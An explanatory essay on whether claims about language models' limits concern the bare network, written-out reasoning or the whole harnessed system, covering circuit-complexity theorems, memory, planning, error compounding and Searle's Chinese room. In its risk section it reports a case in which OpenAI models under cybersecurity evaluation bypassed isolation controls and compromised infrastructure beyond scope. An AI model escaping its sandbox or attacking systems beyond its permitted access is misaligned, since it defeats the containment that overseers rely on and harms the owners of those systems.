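# Whether claims about AI's limits concern the bare model or the whole system

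## What "the AI" means in a claim about its limits

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to produce a likely continuation of a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such a model. Critics have argued that language models cannot plan, cannot remember and cannot act on their own. Others answer by pointing to long tasks that systems containing these models have completed.

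The two sides in a dispute about AI's limits are often talking about different things. "The AI" may mean the trained network alone, the network together with the reasoning it writes out, or a working system with tools, stored notes, checking software and many copies running at once. The *unit* of a claim is the thing the claim is about, and "the AI cannot plan" can be true of one unit and false of another.

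### From text to the next token

The network takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. One run of the input through the network is a *forward pass*. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, a philosophical study of whether language models are agents, trace the steps in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 whose basic design later models have largely kept. Software first cuts the text into tokens, so that "Elephants don't play" becomes five: Ele, phants, don, 't, play. Each token becomes a list of 12,288 numbers, adjusted to record its position. The resulting grid goes through 96 blocks in a fixed order. Every block has an attention step, which combines information from different places in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the result. At the end each of the 50,257 tokens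 in the vocabulary has a score s, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Easy and hard questions go through the same 96 blocks, so the model can do only a limited number of sequential computation steps in one pass.

A sampling routine then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until a stop token comes up or the text reaches its maximum length. The network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout. Barandiaran and Almendros stress that the network has no memory of its own between passes, so whatever carries over has to be in the text. (Serving software does cache intermediate results, but it could recompute them from the same text.) They suggest testing this by asking a chatbot to think of a number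 and keep it secret, since a plain chatbot has nowhere to store the number.

A *reasoning trace*, also called chain of thought, is text that the model writes before its answer and that then becomes part of its own input. It gives the model somewhere to store intermediate results. Each token of the trace requires one more forward pass, so a thousand-token trace puts a thousand passes in sequence, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced. In the secret-number test, the trace can hold the number if the surrounding software keeps the trace until the next turn. The term *bare model*, meaning the trained network with fixed weights, a prompt and nothing else, therefore needs a note each time on whether the model may write out its reasoning.

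### What a harness adds

Text alone does not open a web page or edit a file. Other software has to find the request in the model's output and carry it out. That software is the *harness*, which is everything around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Some writers call it a "scaffold" or "scaffolding". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula Agent = Model + Harness.

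Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write out one turn of the loop. Let g be the task goal, x_t the raw signal from the environment at step t, and μ_t the notes and records that the harness is holding. Then

o_t = Observe(x_t, μ_t)
c_t = Context(g, o_≤t, μ_t)
y_t ~ M(· | c_t)

The harness converts the raw signal into a readable observation o_t. It assembles the goal, the observations so far and the stored notes into a context c_t, from which the model M generates a proposal y_t. The harness then executes whatever it permits of the proposal, feeds the result back and updates μ. The model appears in only one of the three lines, and the harness may refuse its proposal.

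*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) illustrates the parts with a web research agent. Its standing prompt contains instructions to prefer primary sources and flag conflicting evidence. The loop draws up a search plan, works through it in stages and stops when the questions are answered. Tools let the agent search, open pages and extract text from PDFs. A memory store keeps the source list and findings across the session. A *verifier*, meaning anything that judges whether an output is right, checks that the cited pages support the final claims. The harness also sets permissions, so the agent can search automatically but needs the user's approval to sign in to a site.

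Memory needs the most supporting software, because long tasks outgrow the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes several remedies. With compaction, the model summarises its history and continues from the summary. A memory tool writes files that later sessions can read. Anthropic's service also keeps a complete log of events outside the window, so the harness can retrieve details missing from a summary.

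### A ladder of units

These pieces give six units, from the smallest to the largest.

| Unit | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The network and an input; yields one token | The token after "Elephants don't play" |
| A sampled reasoning trace | Many passes, with room to write before answering | A model working through a sum in text |
| A model behind a commercial interface | Unseen instructions, perhaps unseen reasoning and tools | A chatbot, or a paid programming interface |
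| A model in a general-purpose harness | Loop, tools and memory that serve many kinds of task | Claude Code, Codex CLI |
| A model in a task-specific harness | The designers' knowledge of the task | Voyager, a GPT-4 system for playing Minecraft |
| Many agents with a verifier and human staff | Parallel copies, checks on their work, people who set goals and repair the setup | An engineering team directing coding agents |

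The commercial interface causes the most confusion because users cannot see what produced an answer. Plant's 2023 blog post *ChatGPT* described a system with no inner monologue. He added in 2025 that newer systems do have one, which the service may or may not display. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* relays the linguist Tal Linzen's complaint that a language model joined to a Python interpreter is no longer just a language model, though it may look like one from outside. A user who gets the right answer to a sum from such a service cannot tell from the answer whether the network, a hidden monologue or a calculator produced it.

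General-purpose and task-specific harnesses differ in how much of the task their designers have already worked out. Zhang and colleagues observe that a harness with extensive task-specific support may contribute part of the solution. In the broadest systems, people contribute too. Gertler and colleagues cite a team at OpenAI whose product reached about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools and internal structure it needed to pursue its goals.

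The levels overlap somewhat. Developers now train models with particular harnesses, so the weights are already partly adapted to those harnesses. Trott also asks whether the web pages behind a search tool belong to the system or to its environment, and thinks the answer depends on which behaviour one wants to explain.

### Shanahan's distinction

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gave an early clear statement of the difference between model and system. Shanahan imagines a question-answering program called BOT. Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda, and BOT answers Burundi. The "bare-bones" model inside BOT receives a fragment of text to continue. Software has placed Alice's question after a short script in which a user questions a knowledgeable assistant, which makes an answer the likely continuation.

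Shanahan calls it a category mistake to say that the bare-bones model knows Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model captures which words tend to follow others, and that is different from a judgement about geography. It makes sense to ask whether BOT as a whole knows this, but he still answers no, because BOT cannot check its words against the world or revise them in light of what it finds. Adding web search, images or a robot body makes talk of belief less strained, though in 2022 he advised caution even about robots. He found reasoning harder to settle than belief, because logic works the same way whatever the words refer to and so does not require contact with the world. He worried about whether the reasoning could be trusted, and one remedy he offered was to put the model inside a larger system, an algorithm whose steps follow the rules of logic.

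Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that his point was about a hierarchy of systems, in which the word "belief" fits better the higher one goes. A text-only chatbot cannot look to see whether a pot is full of water, whereas a system with a camera and a body could. He denies having meant, as many readers thought, that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, oppose the "Just an X" sceptic more strongly and argue that ChatGPT is already a complete cognitive agent.

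Shanahan's conclusion is about how words such as "believes" should be used, and it does not settle how well any of these systems performs a task. The distinction between the bare model and the whole system also applies to performance, where it is easier to test.

### Long multiplication

A model asked to multiply 4,729 by 863 without showing any working might get it wrong. The answer, 4,081,127, is only a few tokens long, and the model has to get the first token right before it has written any partial results. If it can reason in writing, the same weights may produce 3,783,200, then 283,740, then 14,187, and add them correctly. If it has a calculator, the model only has to copy the two numbers into a request and copy out the result.

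A system can do things that one of its parts cannot, as the calculator example shows. A sceptic who concludes from the first result that AI systems cannot multiply overlooks this, and an enthusiast who concludes from the last that the network can multiply makes the same mistake. Trott notes that this mistake has practical consequences. Someone building a maths tutor who has read that "LLMs can do arithmetic" may install a plain model and get much worse answers than the system with the calculator gave.

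Either inference can be made valid by adding a premise. The sceptic needs to show that every route to the result depends on the missing ability and that nothing else in the system supplies it. This is true of some failures. If the model miscopies a digit, for example, the calculator returns the correct product of the wrong numbers. Mathematical proofs about a single forward pass can establish what the model alone cannot do, but they don't establish this premise. The enthusiast needs to show that the harness did not do the relevant work, which a total score cannot show. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) lists extra guidance, extra computation, constraints on actions and chances to repair mistakes as things that can each change the success rate.

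A harness can also limit a model's performance. Zhang and colleagues describe interfaces so awkward for a particular model that they keep it from using abilities it has. So a system's failure is weak evidence about the network until someone has tried a better setup.

### Planning, memory and autonomy

Some sceptics specify whether they mean the bare model or the whole system. In the conference paper *Position* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". The qualifier "by themselves" allows for a larger system that plans with a model's help.

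Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of language models, has made a claim about whole systems. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no current "agentic systems" can predict the outcome of their actions, which he regards as necessary for planning well. A harness can partly make up for this gap. For example, a coding agent can make a change in a sandbox, run the tests and discard the change if they fail, so it tests the result instead of predicting it. This works when mistakes are minor and reversible, but not for a bank transfer or a robot arm next to a person. In those cases, LeCun's objection still applies to the whole system unless another component, such as a simulator, predicts the outcome.

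The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the most cited sceptic on memory. Patel (2025) wrote that "LLMs don't get better over time the way a human would". He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for his show, and he reported that a model would begin to pick up his preferences partway through an essay but lose that understanding by the end of the session. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him about this gap between LLMs and humans.

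"Memory" can mean several things here. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says models already have superhuman "parametric" memory, the knowledge that training put into the weights. The text in the context window is a second kind. A third is the notes a harness saves between sessions, which mean that "it forgets everything" can be true of the network but false of the system. Patel thought such notes conveyed too little, and compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each failed student away and giving the next one written instructions. He also describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, undoing a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it. A full event log of the kind Anthropic describes could recover that reason. It would not obviously help the saxophone student, who lacks skill rather than information.

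In a reply, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that further training on feedback could work much as human practice does. He said the shortfall in present methods is one of degree, since models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example. Such training would change the weights, so a system that retrains its own model differs from any system built on a frozen one. Patel's complaint about frozen models could be entirely right without applying to a system that retrains its model.

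Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are "devoid of (autonomous) agency". Their standard, drawn from theories that tie mind to living bodies, requires an agent to be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be a sustained source of its interaction with the world. They find that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. They compare the raw model to Leonard, the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who regains some agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. A harness can similarly add a memory file, which lets earlier outputs shape later ones, and a timer, which can start the agent with no person present. The condition about goals is harder to meet by adding parts. In the loop that Zhang and colleagues describe, the goal g comes from outside at every step, however long the agent runs.

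Their philosophical claim may hold at every level, from the bare model to the whole system, but they treat the everyday claim that AI cannot work unattended as an open empirical question. They doubt that it can, because errors accumulate when nobody is watching. If each step is right 98% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a fifty-step job comes out right about 36% of the time (0.98^50). The weak point is the assumption that errors go uncorrected, since a verifier that catches a bad step and triggers another try would change the calculation.

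### Which unit matters for risk

People meet deployed systems, so harm depends on the harness as well as the weights. Gertler and colleagues relay a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. The evaluations ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's products. OpenAI later developed a test and found in preliminary experiments that the production harness and prompt could reduce the models' propensity to attack out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The figure applies only to that evaluation, but it shows that a claim about how dangerous "the model" is can mean little unless it specifies the setup.

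A model that behaves safely in one harness may behave unsafely in another that someone else builds. AISafety.info, an educational site about AI risk, argues that users will inevitably try to make a released model more powerful by adding software, so safety tests should push the model as far as good scaffolding allows.

Forecasts are more often based on the network, because a harness can change in an afternoon, whereas an ability that training has never produced may take years of research. Patel, for example, expected that if progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away, because models could not learn on the job. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, but put learning on the job as well as a person does at 2032. Forecasts that relied on the harness have done badly. According to AISafety.info, some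 people expected scaffolding to improve quickly and almost trivially, perhaps enough to yield general intelligence, but this had not happened.

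## Proofs about one pass through the network and about written-out reasoning

Some limits on language models have been proved mathematically. The proofs concern the transformer, the network design used in GPT-3 and nearly all language models since, and they hold for every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove the limits. The best-known theorem covers a single forward pass on a long input. Other theorems show how much more the network can compute when it can write down intermediate results and read them back.

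### A fixed number of parallel layers

Theorists prove things about a network by comparing it with a circuit, a set of simple logic gates joined by wires. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

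TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, such as n² or n³. The gates are threshold gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a set number. For example, an "at most three" gate returns 0 for the bits 110011 because four of them are 1. A single gate can take in the whole input at once, so TC0 circuits are good at counting, taking majorities and multiplying numbers. They have no obvious way to carry out a long series of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

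Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with realistic arithmetic can solve only problems in TC0. They convert the network into a circuit one layer at a time. They assume that each number inside the network has at most c·log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. A function of so few bits has only about n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of depth three can store the whole table of answers. Attention also has to add up n numbers, one from each position, and threshold circuits can do that at some fixed depth, written d_⊕. A network with d layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth

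3 + (9 + 2d_⊕)·d

The input length n does not appear in this formula, so the depth for GPT-3's 96 blocks is 867 + 192·d_⊕ whether the prompt is a sentence or a book. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to transformers processing all positions in parallel, which also makes them practical to train at huge scale. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

### What the theorem assumes

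The assumption about precision matters less than one might expect. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything relied on numbers of unlimited precision, which no chip provides. Real chips use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, which is fewer than log n once the input is long enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, analysed networks that use a fixed number of bits and round after every addition. These networks fall into a smaller class, AC0, which lacks gates that count, so on long enough inputs they cannot tell whether the number of 1s is odd. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 limit to precision far higher than is practical.

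The theorem is also asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the input grows without limit while the depth stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve a hard problem when the input is short. The theorem concerns only perfect solutions, so a network that gets most cases right can be consistent with it, although for some problems other proofs rule out good approximations too.

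Merrill and Sabharwal also state that their setup excludes a network that reads its own earlier output. Anyone who cites the theorem against a model that reasons in writing is therefore applying it to a case it doesn't cover.

The last assumption is that the problem in question lies outside TC0. Without it, a proof that transformers stay inside TC0 does not show that they cannot solve the problem. For many natural problems, nobody had proved this assumption when the theorems about transformers appeared. Merrill and Sabharwal's result on systems of linear equations, for instance, assumes that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Results about tracking a changing state usually assume that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of circuits whose gates take two inputs each and whose depth may grow in proportion to log n. In January 2026,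 *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* still described this separation as a widely believed conjecture.

AI systems have since settled many old questions in this field. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from October, has forty headings for theoretical computer science, but none is for a separation of TC0 from NC1. In November the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. He expects many more such results. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would make the limits on state tracking unconditional, but they would still be limits on one pass through the network.

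### Composing permutations of five objects

Imagine five books on a shelf, numbered 1 to 5, and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The instruction 2 3 4 5 1 means that the book now in second place goes first, the book in third place goes second, and so on, with the first book moving to the end. The task is to give the final order. The first four steps might go like this:

| Instruction | Order of the books afterwards |
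|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 1 3 4 5 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 1 3 4 5 2 |
| 1 2 5 4 3 | 1 3 2 5 4 |
| 3 1 2 4 5 | 2 1 3 5 4 |

Each line depends only on the previous order and the next instruction. Five books have 120 possible orders, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every possible step. A model that writes the current order after each instruction solves the same small problem each time. It can follow a thousand instructions by writing about five thousand digits, without needing a deeper network.

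Without writing, the network has to get the final order from a fixed number of layers. It need not go from left to right. It can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and continue until one is left. This takes ten rounds for a thousand instructions and twenty for a million, so the number of rounds grows slowly, but it does grow. A shortcut of fixed depth would have surprising consequences. David Barrington proved in 1986 that a shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a question about permutations of five objects, so a TC0 solution to this puzzle would make TC0 and NC1 the same class. (Permutations of four objects have a simpler structure, and circuits of fixed depth can compose them.)

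The pairing method also shows that the theorem may matter little for lists of ordinary length. If each round takes a few layers, a network with 96 blocks is deep enough for a list of a million instructions. The theorem rules out a single network that handles lists of every length, but a real network only receives lists that fit in its context window.

Li and colleagues also tested what small transformers learn when trained from scratch on this task, with fresh random examples for each list length. In most settings, networks that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Networks trained to write out the partial products solved the task. Because the written steps also give a network more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained another group to produce all the partial products in one pass. That group did not solve the task well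 either, which suggests that the gain came from reading the intermediate results back in and not from the extra information in training.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) adds an experiment on puzzles of this family. Small transformers with a written chain reached perfect accuracy at every input length, but fell to chance when the chain was erased after training. The paper also proves that a network without the content of its chain cannot be more accurate on the task than the best shallow circuit, however it is trained. A chain that raises accuracy above that limit must contain a series of steps in which later ones use the results of earlier ones, and longer inputs need a longer series. This holds even if the chain is unreadable or does not accurately describe the reasoning.

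### How many written steps are enough

The effect of a reasoning trace depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can decide with t(n) written steps on an input of n tokens. Write CoT(t) for the problems it can solve in that many steps and TIME(t) for those that a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, can solve in t steps. Then

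TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

up to logarithmic factors on the right. The left half means that each written step can do the work of at least one step of a conventional computer. The right half means that a conventional computer can imitate the whole process at roughly the square of the cost, mainly because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

| Written steps | Rough number when n = 1,000 | What the network can decide |
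|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a tiny, logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can decide, including the book puzzle, and some problems beyond that |
| Any polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

A few words of reasoning make almost no difference to a long problem. Li and colleagues explain this by noting that a trace of log₂ n binary tokens, where n is the length of the problem, has only n possible contents. A wide, shallow circuit can work out in parallel what would follow from each of them, then pick the one the network would have written. With longer traces, the number of possibilities grows too fast for this.

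Li and colleagues also prove that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. The network writes the output of one gate per token, and attention fetches the two earlier values that the next gate needs. Each written value becomes part of the input, so later computation on it starts again from the first layer. They use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model that printed a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered at once. Their explanation is that the dots held no intermediate results, even though they took up as many tokens as a solution would have.

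These constructions use idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal's lower bound assumes attention spread evenly over the selected positions and slightly altered normalisation, the step that rescales values between layers. It also assumes that the network's numbers become more precise as the trace gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. For a prompt of n = 100,000 tokens, n² steps would mean generating ten billion tokens.

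Later work sets lower bounds on the length of a trace. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study transformers in which each attention head picks out a single position. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises such bounds. Checking whether the number of 1s is odd, multiplying and finding a median all need a number of steps at least proportional to the input length. For finding a route through a network of one-way links with no loops, the bound is the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. Parity and multiplication both lie in TC0, so the circuit theorem alone would allow a single pass to solve them. Amiri and colleagues note that trained transformers seem to need written steps for these problems too, which suggests that real models can do less in a single pass than the circuit theorem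 allows.

No trace length is enough for every problem. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising the number of steps from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, always makes some new problems solvable, provided that r(n) is at least the input length n. For example, transformers can decide some problems in n² steps that none can decide in n^1.99. The proof takes a classical theorem that computers with more time can solve more problems, and applies it to transformers through known simulations between transformers and Turing machines. A developer who caps the length of a trace therefore also limits which problems the model can solve on large inputs, even if the cap is high.

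### External memory and universal computation

A language model with unlimited room to write can in principle run any program. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, demonstrated this with an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. Without changing the model's weights, he connected it to a memory it could read from and write to, and wrote prompts that made the combination simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. This is a result about a model in a harness, because outside software interpreted the model's replies and managed the memory.

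*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) treats that dependence on outside software as a weakness and removes it by using the growing text of a long generation as the memory. The setup behaves like a Lag system, an old model of computation that reads symbols from the front of a string and adds new ones at the back, and some Lag systems are universal. At any moment, the language model needs to see only the part of the text in its window.

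A very simple system can be universal, however. U₁₅,₂, the machine in Schuurmans's first demonstration, has 15 states and two symbols, so it needs at most 30 rules. A clerk following those rules from a printed card, with enough paper, would also be universal. The results refute the claim that some computations are beyond any system built around a language model. They don't show that a model could write the program it needs or follow the rules correctly for a billion steps.

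The matching negative result is also weaker than it sounds. Schuurmans observes that a deterministic model with a bounded input and no external memory is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. A laptop connected to nothing else is also a finite automaton. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, with 50,257 choices for each, has about 10^9,628 possible contents, so the limit on the number of states is not a practical concern.

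### Planning, memory and acting alone

Merrill and Sabharwal list planning among the problems that one pass cannot solve perfectly. The general planning problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions from a given set, each with conditions and effects, reaches a goal. This problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and a classical theorem separates PSPACE from the version of TC0 that Merrill and Sabharwal use. The impossibility result for planning therefore does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

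The theorem supports the claim that no transformer can solve all planning problems in a single pass, but this helps sceptics only a little. Most specialists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of general planning, and if they are right, conventional planning software also fails on the worst cases. Planning a trip or a software project involves much easier cases, so the theorem does not settle whether a model can do it. Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that models cannot plan "by themselves" also covers models that write out their reasoning, so it needs other evidence.

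Claims about memory also depend on whether the model can write out its steps. The theorems support the claim that a single pass cannot keep track of a state through arbitrarily many changes, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ. They don't support the same claim about a model that can keep notes, since a linear number of written steps is enough. Patel's complaint that models don't get better at a job with practice is outside their scope, because they concern what a network can compute with fixed weights. They don't address autonomy either, since even a universal computer can sit idle until someone gives it a program.

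### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

If long traces are necessary, a model has many chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun has argued in lectures since 2023 that this dooms models that generate text one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of continuations that still lead to a correct answer. If the errors are independent and the text never gets back, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

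P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is about 37%. With a thousand tokens, it is about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that adjustments to this kind of system won't fix the problem and that a different kind is needed.

The arithmetic is right, and the problem is serious for a process that cannot correct itself. But the severity depends on e, since the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens when e is 1% and 6,900 when e is 0.01%. The formula also counts every token as a risk, although many tokens only affect the wording. With both qualifications, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, and a better model only slows the decline.

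What changes the decline is recovery. Like the earlier estimate for a fifty-step job, the formula leaves every error uncorrected, yet a model that writes out its reasoning can notice a mistake and redo the step. Suppose that whenever the work is on a wrong track there is a probability c, at each step, of getting it back on the right one. The chance of being right after n steps is then

P(n) = c/(c + e) + [e/(c + e)]·(1 − c − e)^n

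If c is zero, this becomes LeCun's formula. If e is 0.01 and c is 0.2, the chance of being right falls to about 95% and stays there however long the work goes on, so even a modest ability to catch errors prevents the exponential decline.

The height of the floor depends on how good the corrections are. If the model notices mistakes no more often than it makes them, so that c is also 0.01, its chance of being right is about 57% after a hundred steps and falls towards 50%. The model may also "correct" work that was right, and if it does so at 5% of steps while c is still 0.2, the floor drops from 95% to 77%. These numbers are illustrations, and experiments are needed to measure the important quantity, which is how reliably a model notices its own mistakes. Developers can also work around the problem from outside the model, for instance by taking a vote among several attempts at each step.

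In the book puzzle, a wrong order on line 40 makes every later line wrong. But the instruction and the order on line 39 are still in the text, so the model can redo line 40 if it has a reason to look again. Redoing the line doesn't help if the wrong answer has already led to an irreversible action.

Data on trace length don't settle the question. *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a 2026 finding that longer chains are associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific tasks, while *Ceiling of a Task* notes that longer chains are often associated with better performance on hard problems. Both are correlations. Hard questions tend to produce long traces and wrong answers, so the first finding could appear even if every extra token helped.

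Formal proofs are stronger evidence. Aaronson reports that AI companies have repeatedly backed their mathematical results with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A formal proof of a research result can run to many thousands of tokens, and a single wrong token can make the checker reject it. If models made uncorrected errors at a rate of 1% per token, they would essentially never produce such proofs. Either the models make far fewer errors, or something, possibly Lean itself, catches them. The proofs are therefore evidence against LeCun's conclusion as applied to whole systems, but they don't show how long a bare model can continue correctly without help.

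### What a network can express and what training finds

A proof that no transformer can do something applies to every trained model that fits its assumptions, but a proof that one can do it shows only that suitable weights exist. Those weights are often built by hand, and training may never produce them. Li and colleagues' construction even allows a different network for each input length. So someone can accept that written-out reasoning makes transformers as powerful as any polynomial-time computer and still doubt that ChatGPT has learned to use it that way.

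*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies this gap in a small task, following a chain of links. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the task perfectly in one step, but a single-layer transformer can solve it by writing out the links. Training rewards only correct final answers, and several strategies earn a high reward, from following the chain efficiently to wandering through it at length. This training provably leads to step-by-step reasoning, but only with the right kind of training data.

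Counting shows the gap in models that people use. Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026) tested 126 model variants with all tools switched off. Each model was shown rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked for the number of items as a single integer. The test began with rows of about 32 items. At each stage a model saw sixteen rows with lengths within 20% of a central length, and it passed if its average error was below 5% of that central length. The rows got longer after each pass, and a failure started a search for the exact length at which the model broke down.

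Every model eventually miscounted, generally at lengths far below its advertised context window, although newer models often got further. A model would count correctly up to its limit and then abruptly jump to a round number such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from it. Versions trained to reason often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions but improved little, and some did worse.

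Dai and Fan also examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that made its first mistake at 27 items. Up to that point, activity along one direction in the network rose with the true count, and beyond it the pattern disappeared. When they copied internal activity from a run with a different count into a run with ten items, the model's answer changed, so the activity helped produce the answer. They conclude that the model has a limited supply of count-like states, and compare this to counting on fingers.

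The TC0 theorem does not explain these failures. Threshold gates work by counting, so the theorem does not rule out a transformer that counts long rows in one pass. Li and colleagues' result for fixed precision does rule out exact counting once rows are long enough, but it does not specify a length, and 27 items is very short. Training probably did not produce a general method. Dai and Fan regard the cause as unresolved and suggest that limited precision, position encoding and the lack of recurrence may contribute.

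Dai and Fan's comparison of reasoning and ordinary versions does not fully support their claim that extra tokens cannot rebuild a lost count. In theory, a linear number of written steps is enough for counting, because a transformer can then imitate a machine with a counter. The comparison shows only how the reasoning versions used their tokens when asked for one integer. A model that numbered every item might do better, though it might also lose its place among several hundred identical letters. Dai and Fan acknowledge that, for commercial models, they could not fully observe the hidden prompts or how the service accounted for reasoning tokens.

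Dai and Fan warn that AI systems for coding and planning are open to the same sudden, silent failures. They tested only the network, and their claim about whole systems holds only where the system relies on the network to keep count. A coding agent can count a row of letters with a one-line script, and Dai and Fan list external memory and explicit intermediate states among the remedies. But the agent has to identify when it needs the script, because a model that has lost count still returns a plausible number.

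## The Chinese room and the reply that the whole system understands

The theorems about transformers concern what a network can compute. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that no computation is enough for understanding, however good its results. The best-known objection is that he looked for understanding in one part of a system when it might belong to the whole.

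Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

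### The man in the room

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. They also give him rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another and for choosing symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols he hands back "the answers".

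Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell that he understood one language and not the other. The argument then runs:

1. The man does everything that a computer running the program would do.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

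Searle adds that the details of the rules don't matter, since a person could follow any formal rules without knowing what the symbols mean. He denies that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. But he accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

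The man in the room has a ledger of rules, scratch paper and files of Chinese symbols. According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, understanding belongs to the man and these materials together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the reply as charging that the example directs attention to the wrong agent.

Searle found it hard to believe that a man who understands no Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, form a system that does. But he has to accept that a whole can sometimes understand what its parts don't, since he understands English and no single neuron in his brain does.

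Searle's main answer was to suppose that the man memorises the rules and the files and does all the work in his head. He can even leave the room and work outdoors. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because everything in the system is now in the man.

The philosopher and logician Jack Copeland objected to Searle's inference in both versions. In the first, the man is part of the system, and Searle infers that the whole system doesn't understand because the man doesn't. In a passage that *Block's Reply* reproduces, the philosopher Ned Block cites Copeland and illustrates the mistake with an example. Even if Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, his company may have.

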